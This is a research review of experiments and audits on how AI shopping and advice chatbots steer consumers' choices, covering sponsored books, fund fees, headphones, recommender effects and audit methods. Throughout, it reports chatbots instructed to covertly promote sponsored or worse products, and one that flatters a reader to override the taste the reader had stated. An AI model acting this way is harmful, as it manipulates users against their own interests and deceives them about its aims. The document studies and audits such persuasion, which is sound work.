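Of the 404 people who used the persuasive chatbot, 247 chose a sponsored book. With the plain chatbot, 108 out of 403 did. Since the groups were random, we can expect that about 108 of the 404 would have chosen a sponsored book without any persuasion. That leaves 139 people, or 56% of the 247, who would have chosen something else. In percentages, the calculation is

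(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 = 34.4 / 61.2 ≈ 56%

This is a minimum, because persuasion may also have driven some people away. If the sales talk annoyed 20 people into refusing a sponsored book they would otherwise have taken, the chatbot diverted 159 of the 247, or 64%. Chance variation could make the minimum itself higher or lower, since the margin of error for the 34.4 points runs from about 25 to 43.

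The diverted share also depends on the baseline. It rises to 63% when the baseline is the search page instead of the plain chatbot. The share is 34% for the chatbot that hid its aim, with the plain chatbot as the baseline. None of these figures includes people whom the chatbot moved from one sponsored book to another.

Nobody can identify the 139, and reading the conversations won't help, because the chatbot tried to persuade the other 108 as well. A regulator could use the 56% to estimate how many sales a company gained through persuasion, but not to decide which customers should get a refund.

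To say more about individuals, researchers need to know what each person wanted beforehand. Salvi and colleagues asked people about their reading habits before the task, but not what they thought of particular books. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) measures people's preferences before personalised recommendation algorithms influence their choices. Schleef can then check whether a recommendation led someone to a better or worse option, judged by their earlier preferences.

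### Whether people noticed

Fewer than a quarter of the people who used the persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias. On average, 80% of the books these people said it favoured were sponsored, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. So most people who missed the promotion suspected nothing, rather than suspecting the wrong books. The "detection accuracy" in the table combines how many people noticed bias with how accurately they identified the sponsored books, scoring everyone who noticed nothing as zero.

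Some people will report bias whatever they see. In the search group, 12% said they had noticed some, but only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, which is close to what guessing would produce. When the chatbot hid its aim, 15% reported bias, which isn't reliably more than in the search group. A company that relies on complaints would therefore hardly notice the difference between a search page and a chatbot that secretly promotes products.

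In the labelled group, 60% said they had noticed no bias, even though the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some books and the labels showed which ones. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when they judged the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that open promotion doesn't count as "bias", the word used in the question.

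In January 2024, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in Britain talk to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore* (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). The assistant subtly promoted one novel to half of the participants and the other novel to the rest. Participants then said which one they would buy, although they didn't actually buy it. About 36% of them would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other novel to them.

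Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants correctly said that the assistant was trying to influence them, and nearly all of those knew which book it favoured. Several differences could explain why so many more people noticed in this experiment. Favouritism is easier to spot with only two books. The researchers had also told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and they offered £2 for correct answers about the steering. Because detection rates depend heavily on the situation and on how researchers ask, an auditor shouldn't apply either experiment's figure to a real shop.

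The steering changed the choices of people who noticed it as well as those who didn't, though the effect seemed somewhat stronger among those who didn't. People weren't randomly assigned to notice, however. A clumsy or forceful push is easier to notice, and people who notice may differ in other ways. But in Salvi and colleagues' labelled group, more people noticed and more than half still chose a sponsored book, which also suggests that noticing doesn't stop steering from working.

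Werner and colleagues had no group with a neutral assistant. They argue that such a group's results would always fall between those of the two steered groups. That is plausible, but without the neutral group we can't tell how much of the 36% came from pushing people towards each novel.

### Why steered buyers valued their books as much as others

In the persuasive group, 38% of people kept their book instead of taking the dollar, compared with 30% in the plain chatbot group and 33% in the search group. These differences could be due to chance. People in the persuasive group were also about as confident as the others that their book suited them. If the chatbot had talked readers out of a clear favourite among the five books, they should have ended up with a book they wanted less, and more of them should have taken the dollar than in the other groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the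 chatbots created genuine conviction.

These averages could hide a loss among participants the chatbot diverted, because they also include people whose choices it didn't change. The margin of error allows the share who kept their book to be at most 1.8 points lower than in the plain chatbot group. If that whole difference came from the 34.4% of participants whom the chatbot diverted, the share of them who kept their book fell by at most 1.8 / 0.344, or about 5 points. The same calculation with the search group gives 12 points. So the chatbot can't have left most diverted participants with books they didn't want, but a moderate loss is possible.

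The chatbot may have made people want the sponsored book as much as they would have wanted their own favourite, which would be an induced preference in the full sense. But many readers may also have been easy to satisfy. The catalogue came from popular lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and the system had already picked out books that matched the request. Someone who would be happy with any of the five has no firm ranking for the chatbot to overturn, so she loses nothing when it changes which one she picks.

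The keep-or-swap results fit this second explanation better. In every group, more than 60% of people preferred $1 to a book that would cost about $7 in a shop. In a pilot, almost everyone took the money when the researchers offered $2. People who barely want any of the books can't lose much by ending up with a different one. (They did say, on average, that they were likely to read the book within a month, but saying so cost them nothing.)

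A better test would compare the book with another book instead of with cash. After someone chose a book, researchers could ask how much they would have to pay her to swap it for another on the same list. A reader who would be happy with either might accept ten cents, while one who had formed a real preference would ask for more. If users of a persuasive chatbot asked for more than users of a plain one, that would be good evidence that the persuasive chatbot had strengthened their preferences.

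Werner and colleagues come closer to such a test because their participants rated both novels. People found the promoted novel 19% more attractive, which suggests that the assistant changed opinions as well as swaying close decisions. But they rated the novels after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. A higher rating can also reflect a new belief about the novel rather than a new taste, as when someone who already liked moving love stories learns that *Norwegian Wood* is one.

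One of their conversations looks more like an attempt to change a taste. A participant said that she or he mostly liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant, which was promoting the realistic *Norwegian Wood*, admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy. It then asked whether it wasn't exciting to try something new. When the participant agreed, it recommended *Norwegian Wood* on the grounds of "your adventurous spirit". The assistant had replaced the reader's stated taste with a flattering description that suited the other book. (The researchers had told it not to lie, and it didn't need to.)

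The debriefing gives some evidence on whether people accept how their preference arose. About 152 people in the persuasive group had kept their book. After learning about the sponsorship, 26 of them took the dollar instead, so about 83% still wanted the book. Five people switched from the dollar to the book.

This is weaker evidence of endorsement than it seems. Most participants had already taken the dollar, so they had no way to show that they objected. Those who did switch may have been reacting to hearing that the study was about manipulation by AI, rather than objecting to the persuasion itself. The share of people keeping their book also fell by 3.2 points in the plain chatbot group, and it fell as much in the labelled group as in the other persuasive groups, although the labels had already shown people which books were sponsored. A decision made a minute after the debriefing also can't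 show whether a preference lasts.

### How the chatbots persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues looked for eleven persuasive techniques in the 1,207 conversations with persuasive chatbots. Three AI models coded the conversations, and a technique counted only if all three found it. The researchers checked a sample against their own judgement and found good agreement.

When it wasn't told to hide its aim or label the books, the chatbot praised almost every sponsored book in glowing terms and rarely did so for the others. Compared with sponsored books, the others were 55 percentage points more likely to get a caveat or warning, such as a remark that some readers found the book slow, and 42 points more likely to get a flat, perfunctory description. On average, the chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about each of the others.

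Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored book did. The researchers estimated how much more likely people were to choose a sponsored book when a chatbot always used a given technique in the sponsor's favour than when it treated all books alike. The estimated increase was 21 percentage points for adding caveats to the other books, 19 for describing them flatly, and 12 for linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Praise had no measurable effect, but nearly all sponsored books were praised, so the researchers had few unpraised ones for comparison.

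These estimates don't prove that the caveats caused the choices, because the researchers didn't randomize when the chatbots used them. The chatbots may have added more caveats when the other books really were a poor match, and people would then have been more likely to choose the sponsored book anyway. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign which techniques a chatbot may use.

Even so, the results suggest that checking facts would miss most of the persuasion, since claims that the catalogue showed to be false were only 3 points more common for sponsored books. In the headphones case, a judge should read what the assistant wrote about the $90 pair as carefully as what it wrote about the $160 pair. "Decent sound, though some people find them uncomfortable" may be true of both pairs, even if the assistant says it about only one.

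### When people spend their own money

Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment didn't pay for the books and were asked not to look for information elsewhere, both of which probably made persuasion easier. But a real advertiser would promote books to readers likely to enjoy them, which could work better than promoting books at random. The experiment also covered only one kind of cheap product, so we don't know how well the results apply to a laptop or a mattress.

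In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search, and the others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

People who used an AI assistant spent more than those who searched on their own. The increase was largest with the customised version, averaging more than €1. The items they bought were not rated higher on Amazon. The assistants tended to recommend well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best sellers. The customised version also used slightly warmer language, and it told one person who wanted a black T-shirt that a slightly more expensive one might save money in the long run.

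Zac and Gal conclude that the assistants raised prices without improving value. But ratings are only a rough guide to value. They don't measure whether a shirt suits its buyer, and buyers may judge a €14 shirt more strictly than a €9 one. The groups were also small, at about 66 people each if they were equal in size.

Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also raised spending, although the researchers hadn't told them to sell anything, and this may be the more important result. The plain chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment had almost no influence, but it selected books from a fixed catalogue and wrote no descriptions. An assistant that is free to choose and describe products can affect what people buy without any commercial instruction. An auditor therefore can't assume that an assistant with its sponsorship switched off is a neutral baseline.

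Compared with people using search, those with AI help also reported lower trust and found the task harder, but they still spent more. General distrust of an assistant doesn't seem to stop people from following its suggestions.

### When one product is clearly better

With books and T-shirts, researchers can't say for certain that a person chose badly. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided this problem by giving participants a choice with a right answer. Participants first decided how much of a fixed income to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same invented share index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

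Which fund is better depends only on the size of the payments. For someone who invests 45 units per period, the fees leave this much of each payment, before any gains or losses:

- Fund A: (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1
- Fund B: (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8

Fund A is better for her, but fund B is better for someone who invests 100 units, because it leaves 91.2 and fund A leaves 89.2. The index multiplies both results by the same amount, so neither the market's performance nor the participant's attitude to risk changes which fund is better.

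Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. That share rose to 87.2% when a chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. The underlying model, GPT-5 mini, had identified the better fund in 99% of trials when researchers asked it which was better, so the bad advice came from the instruction to promote a fund, not from a lack of ability.

When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 65.6% of people chose it, compared with 36.3% without advice. If the chatbot drove nobody towards the better fund, the diverted share is (65.6 − 36.3) / 65.6, meaning the chatbot was responsible for about 45% of the wrong choices.

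The share of people choosing the better fund differed by more than 50 percentage points between the two versions of the chatbot. Everyone presumably wanted more money throughout, and the chatbot changed their beliefs about which fund would provide it. So even a very large change in choices can occur without any change in tastes.

In another version, the researchers told people that the chatbot came from a bank and that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. This made no measurable difference, with 90.0% choosing correctly after good advice and 35.2% after bad advice. But the researchers didn't say which fund earned the bonus, so a suspicious person couldn't tell which way to adjust. Salvi and colleagues' labels did identify the promoted products, so their result is stronger evidence that people don't discount advice enough even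 when they could.

Human advisers who earned a commission also influenced people, though less than the chatbot. With ordinary participants as advisers, 80.1% of investors chose correctly after good advice and 48.8% after bad advice. Greubel and colleagues then recruited people who said they worked as financial advisers, and the corresponding figures were 82.2% and 38.4%. That test had only 200 investors, so the small remaining gap between these advisers and the chatbot after bad advice could be due to chance.

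The chatbot also swayed people who would have chosen well on their own. Among those who invested enough for fund B to be better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when a chatbot promoted fund A. Some of those who chose fund B may have done so only because it had the lower percentage fee, a rule of thumb that a confident chatbot could easily undermine.

Satisfaction ratings were a poor warning sign. On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot 4.08 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. That difference is reliable across hundreds of people, but a company that saw an average of 3.75 would have no obvious reason to think its assistant was costing customers money.

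Most shopping choices have no right answer, but researchers can design one that does. They could offer the headphones shopper the same $160 pair from two sellers that differ only in total price, including delivery. If an assistant persuades people to buy from the more expensive seller, those people have made a mistake by their own standards, whatever they think about noise cancellation.

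## Testing whether a changed taste lasts

A single-session experiment like the one by Salvi and colleagues ends too soon to show whether a shopper's taste has changed along with her choice. Finding out requires a longer test. Researchers measure people's tastes before anyone uses the assistant, then give it to everyone except a random hold-out group. After a while, they switch it off and measure everyone's tastes again in a place where the assistant doesn't choose or describe the products.

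### Running the test

Experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, show one way to take the first measurement. For *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, researchers asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen, and randomly varied which films the site recommended to each user. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) reports that recommendations changed what users believed about films, and that those beliefs predicted what they would watch. It also describes a procedure for collecting such expectations, which ran on the site for over a year.

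A shop could likewise ask people how much they expect to like several pairs of headphones. To get closer to their tastes, it could have them choose between plain descriptions that differ in price, weight and noise cancellation. A shopper who repeatedly chooses to pay $30 more for a quieter pair shows roughly how much she values quiet. Because these questions might draw attention to noise cancellation, researchers can skip them for a random part of each group and check whether those people end up with the same tastes as the rest.

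The hold-out group uses the shop's ordinary search page. Researchers should compare this group with everyone who had access to the assistant, including people who never opened it. Those who chose to use it may be keener on gadgets than the average shopper, so counting only them would bias the comparison.

After a few months, the shop switches the assistant off for, say, eight weeks. The last measurement then uses unlabelled products in random order, ideally in another shop or in a mock shop that the researchers have built. Several results are possible:

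| What former users do after the switch-off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They choose like the hold-out group everywhere | The assistant changed choices only while people were using it |
| They still choose differently in the original shop, but not elsewhere | The shop's ranking still favours the same products |
| They choose differently elsewhere, until both groups read the same facts about the products | The assistant left them with different beliefs |
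| They choose differently elsewhere even after reading the same facts, and also prefer quieter dishwashers | Their taste for quiet has changed |

A lasting difference could also come from using the product. After a week with her new pair, the headphones shopper said she could never go back, and she might have said the same if they had been a gift. To separate the product's effect from the conversation's, researchers could give noise-cancelling headphones to randomly chosen people in the hold-out group. If they come to care about quiet as much as people who bought a pair after using the assistant, the conversation probably mattered mainly because it led to the purchase.

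### A worked example

Suppose a shop asks people to rate their liking for noise-cancelling headphones from 0 to 100, with these average results:

| | Before | After three months with the assistant | Eight weeks after the switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 | 50 | 47 |
| Hold-out group | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| Difference | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Liking rose by 10 points among users, but it also rose by 4 points in the hold-out group, perhaps because of advertising or a noisy summer on the trains. The estimated effect of the assistant is the difference between these changes:

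(50 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 6 points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The hold-out group serves the same purpose as natural preference shifts in Carroll and colleagues' simulations, but consists of real people. The method assumes that without the assistant, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Random assignment makes that assumption plausible. If people chose their own group, those who avoided the assistant might have been losing interest in gadgets anyway.

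After eight weeks, 3 of the 6 points remain. The shop could report that half of the effect lasted that long, but it would need a later survey to find out whether the remaining half lasts for years or disappears by spring.

The average also doesn't show who changed. All users might have moved by 6 points, or one in ten might have moved by 60 while the others didn't move. A regulator would probably worry more about the second case. The first survey helps to tell the two cases apart.

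The groups have to be fairly large. If individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 20 points, the estimate of 6 points has a margin of error of just under 2 points with 1,000 people in each group. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 5.5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost 12.

### How dropout, novelty and fashion distort the result

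The average rating in a survey can change because some people leave, even if nobody's taste has changed. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 100 users rate noise-cancelling headphones at 60 and the other 50 rate them at 20, for an average of 40. The assistant keeps suggesting noise cancellation, which changes nobody's mind but annoys the second group, and 25 of them stop using the shop before the next survey. The average among the remaining 75 people is almost 47.

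Researchers can avoid this error by looking only at how each person's answers change, since everyone who stayed gives the same answer as before. But if some people turn against noise cancellation and then leave, the records won't show that they changed their minds. Researchers therefore need to contact the people who left and, if necessary, pay them to answer the final survey.

People may also follow a new assistant's suggestions partly out of curiosity, so a survey in the second week could show a large effect that disappears by the tenth. One remedy is to give people access in batches, with random start dates. Researchers can then compare new users with people who have had the assistant for months, measuring both groups on the same day so that the time of year doesn't explain the difference.

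The assistant's effect usually looks too small when its users influence the hold-out group, for example by recommending their headphones to colleagues. If liking rises 10 points among users and 4 in the hold-out group, the effect appears to be 6 points. But if 2 of those 4 points came from users' recommendations, the assistant actually raised liking by 8. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, conclude that experimenters can never fully isolate a control group from such indirect effects. Experimenters can reduce the problem by withholding the assistant from whole towns or workplaces instead of individuals. This makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same town influence one another and so provide less independent evidence.

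The assistant can also influence the hold-out group through shared software. A recommender system typically learns from all of a store's customers, so if the assistant's users buy more noise-cancelling headphones, the ordinary search page may start ranking those headphones higher for everybody.

### What the older experiments measured

Cosley and colleagues (2003) tested parts of this design in *Is seeing believing?*, where they asked people to rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the researchers displayed a "predicted" rating one point above or below a person's original rating, the new rating tended to move toward it. Participants could still detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

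These people were remembering films they had seen some time ago, and a displayed number might have filled a gap in their memory. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) therefore tested people's opinions of something they had just watched. In one of its three experiments, 206 people watched and rated the same episode of a little-known situation comedy. Before rating it, most of them saw an invented prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, while a control group of 29 saw none. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from a system still in early development.

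In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found that displayed ratings pulled viewers' ratings towards them. The size of the effect depended on how reliable the system seemed, so people weren't just copying the last number they had seen. In an experiment with jokes, the effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the predicted rating.

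Because people rated the episode right after watching, the experiments can't show that anyone's taste in comedy changed. The prediction may have changed how some viewers used the rating scale without changing how much they enjoyed the episode. The results still matter for the longer test, because showing predicted ratings in the final survey would reproduce the influence that the survey is supposed to detect.

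In an experiment by Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray (2003), shoppers gave more weight to the features that a recommendation tool included, and continued to do so when they later chose products without the tool. This is closer to a lasting preference than a rating on a screen, though lasting from one choice to another is much less than lasting for months. The shoppers may also have inferred that the tool asked about a feature because experts consider it important, which would be a new belief rather than a new taste.

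*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on users of Spotify, the music streaming company. Some users, chosen at random, got podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, while others got podcasts popular with people of a similar age and background. The personal recommendations increased podcast listening by 29%. They also made each person's listening about 12% less diverse on average, while the diversity of all users' listening taken together rose by 6%.

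Individual diversity can fall while overall diversity rises. Suppose everyone used to listen to the same two podcasts, and now each person listens to only one, but different people listen to many different podcasts. Similarly, a shop whose total sales cover a growing range of products could still be narrowing what each customer buys.

The researchers also found changes in what people played from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed. This is a weak version of testing people in another shop, but it suggests that the recommendations influenced more than people's immediate choices. However, users may have been returning to podcasts they had already discovered, and nobody measured their tastes before the experiment or after the recommendations stopped.

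### When the recommender changes and the person may not have

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos reminding viewers that it was late. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped once one of the videos appeared in a person's feed, so it added at most one video per person. The average user of the platform gets about 400 videos a day.

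The campaign backfired. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the campaign group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use was 2.2% higher. Among people who never opened the app at night, and so couldn't get the boost, there was no difference between the two groups.

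About 18.5% of people in the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, so the campaign put a reminder in the feeds of an extra 16.2% of people. If the campaign influenced people only through those reminders, the whole 14.75% increase came from that 16.2%, so their late-night use roughly doubled (the researchers put the increase at 93%). The same calculation works for a shopping assistant that many people have access to but few open.

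Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the campaign group. Total use stayed up to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. A researcher might conclude from these figures alone that a week of celebrity videos had given people a lasting taste for watching videos at night.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender changed instead. It had been showing some users too little of a kind of entertainment they would have enjoyed, so they had few chances to show their interest. The system then adjusted their feeds based on their reactions to the celebrity videos. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in the campaign group's feeds than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. These are relative changes, so gaming videos went from about 3.9% of the feed to 4.1%.

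This can imitate a change of taste because the number of things a person watches or clicks on depends on two quantities:

items clicked = items shown × share of shown items that she clicks

Suppose a shop shows the headphones shopper 20 quiet products a month, and she clicks on 5 of them. After her conversation with the assistant, the shop shows her 40 a month, and she clicks on 10. Her clicks on quiet products have doubled, although she is as likely as before to click on any one of them.

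Separating the two quantities helps but isn't conclusive. In the Chinese experiment, people also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching, since a system that knows more about a viewer can pick better videos within each category. They point out that recommendations increased most for the kinds of videos that celebrity fans already tended to see, while the increases in people's likelihood of watching didn't follow that pattern. People also didn't spend more time on live broadcasts, which the feed's recommender doesn't control, so they hadn't simply become fonder of the app.

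This is good evidence that the recommender changed, but weaker evidence that the viewers didn't, because nobody tested them away from the feed. Staying up late can become a habit, and a better feed would make the habit easier to form. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a change in how people felt about the platform. As their theory predicts, the campaign shifted recommendations most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between levels of past exposure are small enough to be due to chance.

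The shop may have saved what the shopper told the assistant about trains and noise, and its home page can go on using that information for months. As well as switching off the chat window, researchers should reset her profile to what it was before she used the assistant, or show both groups the same unpersonalised list. If the difference between the groups then disappears, the shop's software was maintaining it.

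### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The strongest evidence against slow, hidden influence comes from politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot instructed to argue secretly against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

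Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of attitudes, the gap was smaller, but the open conversation's effect was still about ten times as large (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034).

The effect of an open conversation fades, but some of it can last. In a British experiment reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people talked to GPT-4o, which tried to change their opinion on a political issue. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left after a month, still far more than eight weeks of covert persuasion achieved.

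Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have that conversation. This reasoning applies less well to shopping, because someone who opens a shopping assistant has already raised the subject and asked for a recommendation. Many shoppers also have no earlier opinion for the assistant to overcome. The headphones shopper had never thought about noise cancellation, while the participants in the political experiment already held a view that the chatbot argued against.

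A purchase can also prolong the effect of a conversation. The headphones shopper wears her new pair every morning, while someone who briefly changes her mind about a tax has little to remind her of it. If the shopper turns out to enjoy the quiet, even a brief influence on her choice could start a lasting taste.

Other differences suggest the opposite. People buy headphones every few years, and a conversation with a shopping assistant may last only a few minutes. An assistant therefore has few chances to repeat a message about any one product, and reviews, friends and other shops may contradict it between conversations. A broader message, such as "good products cost more", could come up in every conversation, so it would be better suited to a long test.

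Neither Luo and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues studied a shopping assistant, so applying their results to one involves some guesswork. The political experiment gives good reason to doubt that an occasional covert slant gradually transforms people's tastes, but much less reason to doubt that an open recommendation followed by months of using the product can do so. A shop could test both, but detecting an effect as small as the covert one would take many participants. If individual changes vary as much as in the worked example, the shop would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have a reasonable chance of detecting a 1-point difference.

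## Auditing an assistant from outside

Regulators, journalists and consumer groups usually have neither a company's records nor a hold-out group, but they can ask an assistant questions and record its answers. To audit an assistant this way, they collect questions that real shoppers ask and put them to both the consumer product and the developer interface, which software uses to send requests straight to a model. They repeat each question, then change one thing at a time and compare the recommendations with a measure of quality that doesn't come from the assistant.

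### Asking real questions more than once

Auditors who invent their own questions tend to write more clearly than shoppers do. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues instead searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and found 2,528 real requests for buying advice. They selected 117 general questions about physical products, typically about eight words long, and submitted them with the original spelling. The people in these collections are keener on technology than most, so the questions are better evidence of how people phrase requests than of what they shop for.

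In September 2026 the researchers put each question three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to OpenAI's and Google's developer interfaces, and to Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. They used a Dutch internet connection and didn't log in. This setup makes the answers comparable, but it doesn't test what ChatGPT would recommend when it can draw on a user's past conversations.

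The products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. They measured overlap by dividing the number of products that appeared in both answers by the number that appeared in either. For example, two lists of five that share two products have an overlap of 2/8, or 25%. The average overlap between repeats was 42% for AI Overviews, 29% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

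With this much random variation, a single answer that puts an advertiser's headphones first is hardly evidence of anything. Suppose an assistant recommends the pair in 40 of 100 runs, and in 50 of 100 after the auditor changes the label. The margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 14 points, so the label may have had no effect. With 400 runs of each version, the margin falls to about 7 points.

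The style of the advice differed more consistently between systems. When ChatGPT recommended a product, it stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It also called a product the best in 73% of these answers, while the other two did so in fewer than half of theirs. An audit can establish these differences, but only an experiment with people can show whether "my pick" sells more headphones than a plain list.

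### Why the developer interface isn't enough

Auditors like developer interfaces because they can choose the model, fix its settings and run thousands of tests cheaply, but shoppers use the website or the app. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the developer interface a fraction of a second after the website had answered it. On average, ChatGPT's website and developer interface had 12% of their cited sites in common, and Gemini's had 15%.

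Part of that gap is ordinary variation, since two runs on ChatGPT's own website shared only 26% of their sources and two runs on Gemini's shared 30%. Switching to the developer interface roughly halved that already low overlap. The researchers can't say why. They tried to match the models, but ChatGPT's website didn't disclose which one it was using. These figures measure overlap in sources, and the recommended products might overlap more.

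The kinds of sources differed too. ChatGPT's website cited mostly magazines and product reviews, while its developer interface cited manufacturers more often. An auditor who tested only the developer interface might wrongly report that ChatGPT gives shoppers the manufacturers' view. Citations are also an incomplete record, since ChatGPT's search through the developer interface returned an average of 37 pages per question and the answer cited about three.

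Auditors can best find out what shoppers receive by testing the consumer product, but the developer interface is better for finding out what causes a model to choose one product over another.

### Changing one thing at a time

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to find what causes a shopping agent to choose one product over another. They showed the agent eight real Amazon products in two rows of four and asked it to buy one for a typical person. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, made small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels at random.

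They then fitted a model that gives each product a score, with the chance of purchase proportional to *e* raised to that score. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, an "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060 to the score. A product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The label multiplies those odds by *e*^1.060, or about 2.9, which raises the chance to 24%. The table shows the new chance after each of three changes, starting from 10%.

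| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the right-hand half of the page. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

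All three models are well over a year old, and the numbers don't reliably carry over even from one version to the next. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and sales moved between products although the catalogue was the same. An audit result should therefore state the date and model version, and auditors need to repeat the audit after an update.

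How much a model reasons before answering can also change the result. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models and found that extra reasoning changed which kinds of nudges worked on them but did not make them immune. An auditor should therefore test the reasoning setting that customers get.

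### Putting a price on a sales phrase

Counting how often a model chooses a product can hide large differences in how strongly sales phrases influence it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed AI models two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of the descriptions. GPT-4o chose the pair with the added sentence in all 144 trials when the sentence called it a best-seller with more than 10,000 buyers, and nearly every time when the sentence was neutral and factual. The two sentences therefore look about equally powerful if we only count choices.

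The researchers then raised the price of the pair with the extra sentence, in steps of up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. They call that premium the sentence's price equivalent. Suppose a model chooses a pair in 60% of trials when it costs 12% more than its rival, and in 30% when it costs 18% more. A straight line between those points reaches 50% at a premium of 14%, which is the price equivalent. For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair, compared with only 2% for the neutral sentence.

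Choice rates and price equivalents can rank phrases in opposite orders. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product described as low in stock 95% of the time, but the phrase was equivalent to a price difference of only 1.6%. In another test, one description said that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, and the other said that one in ten returns it. GPT-4o chose the first product 72% of the time, yet that wording was equivalent to a price difference of 22%. Many weak preferences can produce a high choice rate, whereas a price equivalent measures how much extra a buyer could end up paying.

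A price equivalent also depends on how sensitive a model is to price. An expert endorsement had a price equivalent of 19.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, although both tended to choose the endorsed product when prices were equal. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price gap was 10%, so almost any phrase could appear to have a high price equivalent for that model. To allow for this, auditors need a control test with no sales phrase. They also need to swap the order of the products, because models favour the first one listed.

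Buecheler and colleagues advise treating the figures as rankings and rough estimates. The best-seller claim was worth from 10% to more than 26%, depending on the headphones. They tested mostly older models, but the method works on newer ones and requires only access to a company's developer interface.

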